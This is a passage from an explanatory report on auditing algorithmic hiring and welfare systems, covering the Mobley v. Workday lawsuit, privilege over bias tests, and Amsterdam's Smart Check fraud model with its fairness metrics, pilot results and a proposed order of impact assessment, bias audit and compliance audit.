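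The complaint also had to cover the first step of a disparate-impact claim, that a specific practice caused a disparity. The practice was algorithmic screening, and the disparity was Mobley's repeated rejection from jobs for which he said he was qualified. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* explains that, for causation, the judge relied on the number and timing of the rejections and the allegation of biased training data. Some rejections had arrived outside business hours, within an hour of his application. This was enough for a plausible claim, but a trial would require much more, because one man's rejections don't establish a difference between groups.

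In May 2025 the judge provisionally let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants over 40, and more than 15,000 people have since joined. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts have held that they can't (HR Dive, 2026). She found the EEOC's longstanding view persuasive, so that part of her reasoning could weaken if the agency changes its view.

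Her order of 22 June 2026 goes further on vendors, holding that under California law Workday is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is liable. She also accepted that people who live outside California could sue under that law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she allowed a claim that the tools treat medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery as proxies for illness. She struck out a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

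Workday then asked to appeal the age ruling early. The judge refused, according to Mealey's report *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (7 July 2026).

The case now depends on whether applicants can sue as a group. In September the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability. They cited testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruitment software in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). On 10 November Workday opposed the classes and asked her to break up the age group. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

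*Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) sets out Workday's arguments. Two companies built the three disputed features on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday says there is no evidence that the features scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says that recruiters make the decisions, so a court could only judge job by job whether Workday had acted as an employer's agent.

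The pymetrics records give this last argument some support, because severe gaps appeared in some positions and not others. But some of the models served more than one company, and people whom the same model scored in the same way have more in common than people who merely applied through the same website.

Workday also argues, less convincingly, that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. With about 13 applications for every offer, most applicants would be rejected or hear nothing whether or not the employer had enabled the feature. The useful comparison would be between older and younger applicants' selection rates, with and without the feature. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained doesn't include it.

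No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings so far mean a vendor can't get a case like this dismissed at the outset by arguing that its customers are responsible. That gives vendors a reason to test their tools. New York's law gives them no such reason, because it puts the duty on employers.

### When the audit becomes evidence

Test results can help or hurt a vendor in a discrimination case, so vendors have reason to worry about who will see them. Suppose a vendor's test report shows that its tool selects women at 70% of the rate for men. The report shows that the vendor acted responsibly if it then fixes the tool, but that it knew about the problem if it delays. A vendor that never tested has no such report, though in California the lack of testing can count against it.

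Employers also need to be careful when they fix a tool, because Title VII forbids them to adjust test scores by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because white candidates had done better, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. An employer takes less legal risk if it removes a biased label or an irrelevant input before anyone applies, which is a good reason to test the tool before launch.

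Workday responded by having its lawyers run the tests. The plaintiffs asked for the data, code and results, but on 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected all of them. Judge Lin upheld the decision on 24 June. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, by Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, explains the reasoning. Workday's lawyers had chosen the data, and those choices could reveal their legal thinking. The lawyers used the tests to give legal advice, and Workday never submitted the results to a regulator.

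The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet". The court disagreed, because Workday had mentioned only that the tests existed and hadn't used the results to defend itself in the lawsuit. If Workday does use the results in its defense, it will probably have to hand over the data behind them.

A company can't easily claim privilege for a test that a law requires or that it runs as routine business, so an audit under New York's law would be hard to withhold. Privilege also doesn't cover the underlying facts, so plaintiffs can, in principle, get applicants' records and run their own tests.

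In practice, plaintiffs have struggled to get applicant data. The same order held that Workday didn't control its customers' applicant data, because its contracts give ownership to the customers, as the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) explains. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's federal filings on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools for its own hiring, but those filings can't show how other employers' applicants fared.

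The case for privilege is that companies will look harder for bias if the results can't be used against them. Some New York employers paid for audits and then kept them private, which suggests that companies do fear this. Lawyers also need accurate information to advise a client to fix or withdraw a tool.

But privilege protects a company equally well whether or not it fixes the biases it finds. It can also keep the findings from people who could use them. Workday restricted access to its tests to those who needed them for legal advice, and an engineer who can't see which group a model disadvantages will struggle to correct it. Houston Harbaugh advises clients to keep privileged tests separate from those they run for regulators. A company that follows this advice could end up running a searching test in private and showing the public only a narrow one.

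### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company that takes steps specified in law. Under Colorado's 2024 act, a company that completed its impact assessments and met the other requirements could have claimed this protection against the attorney general's enforcement actions. That would have given companies a clear reason to do the assessments, but it would also have rewarded them for completing one whether or not its forecast was any good. The state would have had to read the assessments closely to tell good forecasts from bad ones.

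US lending law has a narrower rule that addresses some of these problems. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender can keep certain tests of its own compliance confidential only if it takes appropriate action to correct any likely violations it finds. It loses the protection if it uses the results in its defence. A similar rule for hiring would be better than what Workday has, because the company would have to fix the tool to keep the test private.

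The lending rule covers only tests that produce new information, such as sending people to pose as borrowers, and not an analysis of the lender's existing loan files. If the same rule applied to the CV-ranking tool, it would protect a paired test with invented applicants, but anyone who sued could still get the selection rates of real applicants. That seems reasonable, since real applicants need those rates to prove the first step of their claim.

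## Putting one system through all three checks

A discrimination case reaches court only after the harm has happened. To prevent that harm, an organisation has to run its checks earlier and use the results of each check in the next.

| | Algorithmic impact assessment | Bias audit | Compliance audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Whom could the system affect, how badly, and what will its owner do about it? | Does the system treat groups unequally or give them unequal results? | Do the system and its owner meet stated rules? |
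| Object examined | The planned system and the setting for its use | Training data, labels, scores and decisions | Documents, controls and what staff actually do |
| Timing | Before purchase or design, and again before launch | Once there is data to test, then repeatedly during use | Before launch or at fixed intervals, once the criteria exist |
| Evidence | System description, experience with similar systems, views of affected people | Outcome records, group membership, invented test cases | Policies, logs, contracts, test reports, interviews |
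| Standard of comparison | The assessors' judgement, sometimes with a scoring scale | A fairness measure and a limit on the gap | Audit criteria |
| Usual performer | The deployer's own staff | The vendor, a hired auditor or outside researchers | The provider, a hired auditor or a regulator |
| Output | Predicted harms, planned safeguards, sometimes a risk level | Rates and ratios for each group | A finding on each criterion and an overall opinion |
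| What a good result does not show | That the forecast was right | That the decisions are justified, or that untested groups fare equally well | That the criteria cover the harms that matter |

Amsterdam tried to do most of this for Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The case is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists the code and several versions of the model. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of decisions in a public employment system, notes that little evidence exists on how such systems behave once officials use them.

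### Assessments and consultation

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers were already screening every application and sending suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an article from MIT Technology Review. The city wanted a model that would flag fewer people and be right more often. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the aim was to keep people out of debt, since they must repay any excess benefits.

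The model used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes.

The city's public Algorithm Register entry for the model, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection impact assessment, an AI impact assessment, a security scan and a human rights assessment (the IAMA). Utrecht University's Data School designed the IAMA for the Dutch interior ministry, and officials have used it since 2021, according to Data School's *Algoritmes in actie* (2025). The city also relied on the framework that the Netherlands Court of Audit later used for the nine algorithms it audited. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

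The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, first heard of the plan in autumn 2021. Its objections led the city to use fewer inputs and drop age. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead with the experiment.

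### Four measures of the first model

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. Men were wrongly flagged 14% more often than women.

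These comparisons use the city's chosen measure, the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the total number of people in the group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares it with three other measures.

| Measure for the first model | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
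| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too much a measure of the model's efficiency. That reasoning is sound, but the false positive rate would have served the same aim and shown a much larger gap.

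The percentages imply that about 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants and 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. The model wrongly flagged 137 and 177 of them, respectively. Among applicants who needed no investigation, non-Dutch applicants were therefore 70% more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones, whereas by the city's measure the gap was about 30%. Even if the city had brought wrongful flags down to 137 per 1,000 applicants in both groups, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

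The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction from the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. The city needed this comparison to judge whether the model was better or worse than the process it would replace.

### Reweighting the training data

The developers corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had needed investigation, they gave those with a non-Western nationality less weight and those with a Western nationality more. Among people who hadn't, they did the reverse.

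Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases needed investigation. One common method weights the 60 by 0.83 and the 40 by 1.25, so that each group counts as 50. It weights the remaining cases in the same way. Nationality then no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so a model trained on that data is less likely to use proxies for nationality.

In the city's tests, this nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, reflecting the same conflict between fairness measures as the COMPAS dispute. Full-time parents, whom the first model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, also fared worse by comparison than before.

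### The live pilot

Smart Check then screened nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city's register entry gives April to July.

The bias returned, but against different groups. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. In internal tests the model had looked 20% more accurate than caseworkers, but in the pilot it flagged more people than they had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation.

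The extra flags probably arose because more than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of people on benefits. Among Dutch applicants, the first model flagged about 44% of those who needed investigation and 26% of those who didn't. At those rates, if 70 of 1,000 applicants needed investigation, the model would correctly flag about 31 people and wrongly flag about 240. Nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong, compared with four in ten in the test data. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off, a risk score of 0.56, was too low and that the city could have raised it.

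The reversal is harder to explain. A correction fitted to the old cases could have overshot if past investigators had exaggerated the difference between nationalities, or if new applicants differed from old ones, but nobody has established that this happened. Staff judgement also affects the figures, because a flag counts as "wrong" when an investigator later rejects it, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation.

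Chance may have played a part too. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be 12.2%. A z-test of that difference gives 1.4, which is not significant at the 5% level. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, z would be 2.1, which is significant. The gap is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove a lasting bias against women.

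Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved the whole project in autumn 2024.

### Which check caught which problem

| Problem | Who found it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Age as an input | Participation Council | Before the first bias test |
| Bias against migrants and men | The city's bias audit | 2022, before any live use |
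| Caseworkers' bias against women and Dutch nationals | The city's bias audit | Before any live use |
| Bias against women and Dutch nationals in the corrected model | The city's monitoring of the pilot | 2023 |
| More investigations, with no gain in accuracy | The city's monitoring of the pilot | 2023 |
| Bias against parents | Journalists | After the pilot had ended |

The bias audit worked well for the groups it covered, but the city has since confirmed that it never tested for bias against applicants with children. It had reason to, because Amsterdam's older risk scorecard counted parenthood as a risk factor. An impact assessment that listed the groups harmed by earlier systems would have included parents.

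The approvals were the closest thing to a compliance audit, but the table omits them because no published account credits them with finding a problem. A proper compliance audit could have found at least one if its criteria had included whether another analyst could reproduce the bias test from the records. When journalists asked the city to rerun its analysis, staff couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data, and some results differed from the published bias report by more than rounding, though the overall findings held.

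The Amsterdam region's court of audit did examine the city's general framework for controlling algorithms. It found the framework adequate for 49 of 61 relevant risks, according to the city's reply, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (10 October 2023). That count doesn't show which risks were inadequately covered. Gemeente.nu's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt voor AI- en algoritmerisico's* summarises the same audit as finding little attention to fairness, privacy and openness. The city accepted all five recommendations and promised to send high-risk algorithms to its executive for approval. Its reply doesn't name the three algorithms that the auditors studied, so these findings can't be taken as a verdict on Smart Check.

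### Objections that no metric could settle

The Participation Council's main objection was that the city shouldn't screen every applicant by algorithm to find a small number of frauds. The city can measure the share of fraudulent applications and the number of needless investigations, and both are relevant to this objection, but no measurement determines how many innocent people a city may investigate for each fraud it finds. Equal error rates wouldn't answer the objection either, because the city could achieve them by investigating more people in the favoured group.

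Other critics questioned the system's purpose. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, doubted that a government should be allowed to judge people's future behaviour from data about their past. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied. Council members thought the real problems were the cost of living and the city's distrust of them. An advocate for claimants feared that officials would use the system as an excuse when someone tried to correct a mistake.

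Such objections can have legal force without any evidence of bias, even if a system's impact ratios are perfect. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against the legislation behind SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. As *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains, the court held that the law failed to strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and the right to privacy.

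These questions belong in the impact assessment, provided that "don't build it" is a possible result. In Amsterdam, the council's advice changed the inputs but not the decision. Elected city councillors learned of the project in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot, and nobody asked them to vote on it.

### Whether stopping was a success

The pilot served its purpose, because the city set out to learn whether the model was fair and accurate, found that it was neither, and stopped after nearly 1,600 applications instead of running it for years. The city also required proof that the model did not discriminate. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating", and under that standard even an uncertain gap was enough reason to stop.

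The earlier stages did less well. The people the system would affect had advised against it 20 months before the city stopped it, and some applicants went through real investigations in the meantime. The city estimates it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. A councillor wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person.

Stopping the pilot did not remove the bias from the welfare office either. Applications went back to caseworkers, whose own errors the city had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. De Koning's team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. More testing that did not affect applicants would have been reasonable, but continuing the live pilot would have been hard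 to defend.

So stopping counts as a success for live monitoring but only a partial success for the whole process, because there was no plan to correct the caseworkers.

### A working order

The case suggests an order in which each check supplies the next with something to test:

1. **The impact assessment names the groups and the harms.** It starts with whether to build the system at all. For each harm, the team writes down who could suffer it, how to measure it and what result would be unacceptable. For Smart Check, one line might have read "parents, needless investigations, no more often than under caseworkers".
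2. **The bias audit measures them.** The auditor tests every group and harm on the list, and tests the existing human process in the same way. If the data can't support a test, the report records a gap, not a pass.
3. **The compliance audit verifies that both were done and acted on.** The auditor follows each harm from the assessment to a test, from the test to a decision, and from the decision to a change in the system.
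4. **Live results reopen the assessment.** The team sets the triggers before launch, such as a gap between groups, a rise in investigations or a cluster of complaints.

The third step is easy to neglect. Rekenkamer Utrecht, the city's court of audit, found in *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025) that staff didn't apply the internal guidelines consistently and mostly didn't follow up or monitor the risks of algorithms. It adds that, as a result, it isn't always clear whether the city is doing enough to reduce those risks. Assessments alone would not have revealed this. The criterion audit described earlier makes the link harder to skip, because its criteria include the bias test.

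Smart Check shows why the fourth step is needed. Its corrected model still looked fair just before launch, which is when Canada's repeat assessment would take place. A trigger also needs a minimum number of cases, or chance variation over a few weeks could set it off. The minimum should be low for severe harms, since waiting for statistical significance means waiting for more people to be harmed.

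### Evidence that the checks share

The three checks can draw on the same files, which saves work and makes contradictions easier to spot.

| Evidence | Impact assessment | Bias audit | Compliance audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| System description | Predicting who could be harmed | Deciding what to test | Deciding which rules apply |
| Data records | Finding groups that are missing | Calculating rates and errors | Checking sources, access and retention |
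| Test results | Revising the forecast | Comparing versions | Confirming that someone tested and responded |
| Complaints | Finding harms that nobody predicted | Choosing further groups to test | Checking that people got an answer |

All three checks can miss the same mistake. Suppose a system description states that a welfare model doesn't use age, but the model uses the number of years since a person first registered an address, which is a close proxy for age. The assessors read the description and leave older people off their list of affected groups. The bias auditor tests only the groups on that list. The compliance auditor compares the input fields with the description, finds no field called "age" and marks the criterion as met. All three reports are favourable, but they all depend on the description's claim about age.

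If three independent checks each had an 80% chance of catching an error, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). But if all three relied on the same wrong description, that chance could be close to 20%, or higher if nobody questioned the description.

Something similar happened in Rotterdam, which also used an algorithm to select welfare recipients for investigation. The city's internal auditors were satisfied that the developers had thought carefully about preventing bias, partly because the inputs included no protected characteristics such as nationality. The city's court of audit then pointed out that one input, spoken language skill, could indirectly reveal a person's origin. Both findings appear in a document published by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. Rotterdam later told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged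 vulnerable groups disproportionately.

Descriptions also go out of date. Amsterdam's register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still states that the model treats groups more equally than the current process and judges applications better than staff. The pilot results had contradicted both claims two years earlier. openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen panel* reports that the Participation Council "provided valuable input" and that the city eventually discontinued the algorithm, but it omits the council's advice to stop. An auditor who relied on that page could mark "consulted affected people" as met without learning of that advice.

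Reports disagree about how the pilot worked. MIT Technology Review reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. An assessor's risk rating would depend on which account is right.

Each check should therefore confirm part of the description from a separate source. The assessors can ask caseworkers and applicants what happens after a flag, the bias auditor can query the model, and the compliance auditor can follow a few real applications from submission to payment. Complaints are especially useful sources because they come from outside the project team. Every shared document should be labelled with its date and the version of the system it describes.

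### A system that passes each check and still harms people

Suppose another city uses a model to choose which welfare applicants must send extra documents. The model handles 10,000 applications a year and flags 10% of them.

All three checks reach correct findings. The impact assessment rates the risk of wrongful refusals as low because an official makes every decision. The bias audit finds that the model flags 10% of every group tested and makes equally few mistakes about each. The compliance audit confirms that both reports exist, that an official signed every refusal and that the city kept the required records.

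But payments don't start until an official has checked the extra documents, which takes eight weeks. Of the 1,000 people flagged each year, 900 turn out to be entitled to the benefit. They go without it during the check, and some fall behind on their rent. The impact assessment covered refusals but not delays. The bias audit compared groups, and the impact ratio would be 1.00 whether the model flagged 1% of every group or 90%. The compliance auditor had no criterion for waiting times.

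The working order would have given the city a better chance of noticing the delay. A committee like Amsterdam's would probably have raised it at its first meeting. The bias auditor could then have measured how many weeks people went without income, and compared those who had savings with those who didn't. The compliance auditor could have checked the waits against a limit, such as a rule that the city pays an advance after ten days.

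### A system that fails a bias metric but may be lawful

Suppose a hospital is hiring English-Polish interpreters for medical appointments. Applicants interpret a recorded consultation, and a model scores their accuracy. The model selects 48 of 80 applicants of Polish origin (60%) and 18 of 120 others (15%). The impact ratio is 0.25, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, and z is 6.6, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

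The hospital may still have a good legal justification, because a mistranslated dose could kill a patient and most of the people the tool rejected can't interpret well enough. Equalising the selection rates would mean hiring some of those who can't. The hospital should instead check that the scores match the judgement of experienced interpreters, that the cut-off reflects what the work requires, and that no equally good test excludes fewer people.

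The ratio is still worth calculating, because it is how the hospital learns that it needs this evidence. The justification would fail if the model gave extra points for a Polish surname, or took points off for the accent of fluent speakers who had learned Polish as adults. It would be much weaker if the job were booking appointments, which requires less Polish than explaining a diagnosis.
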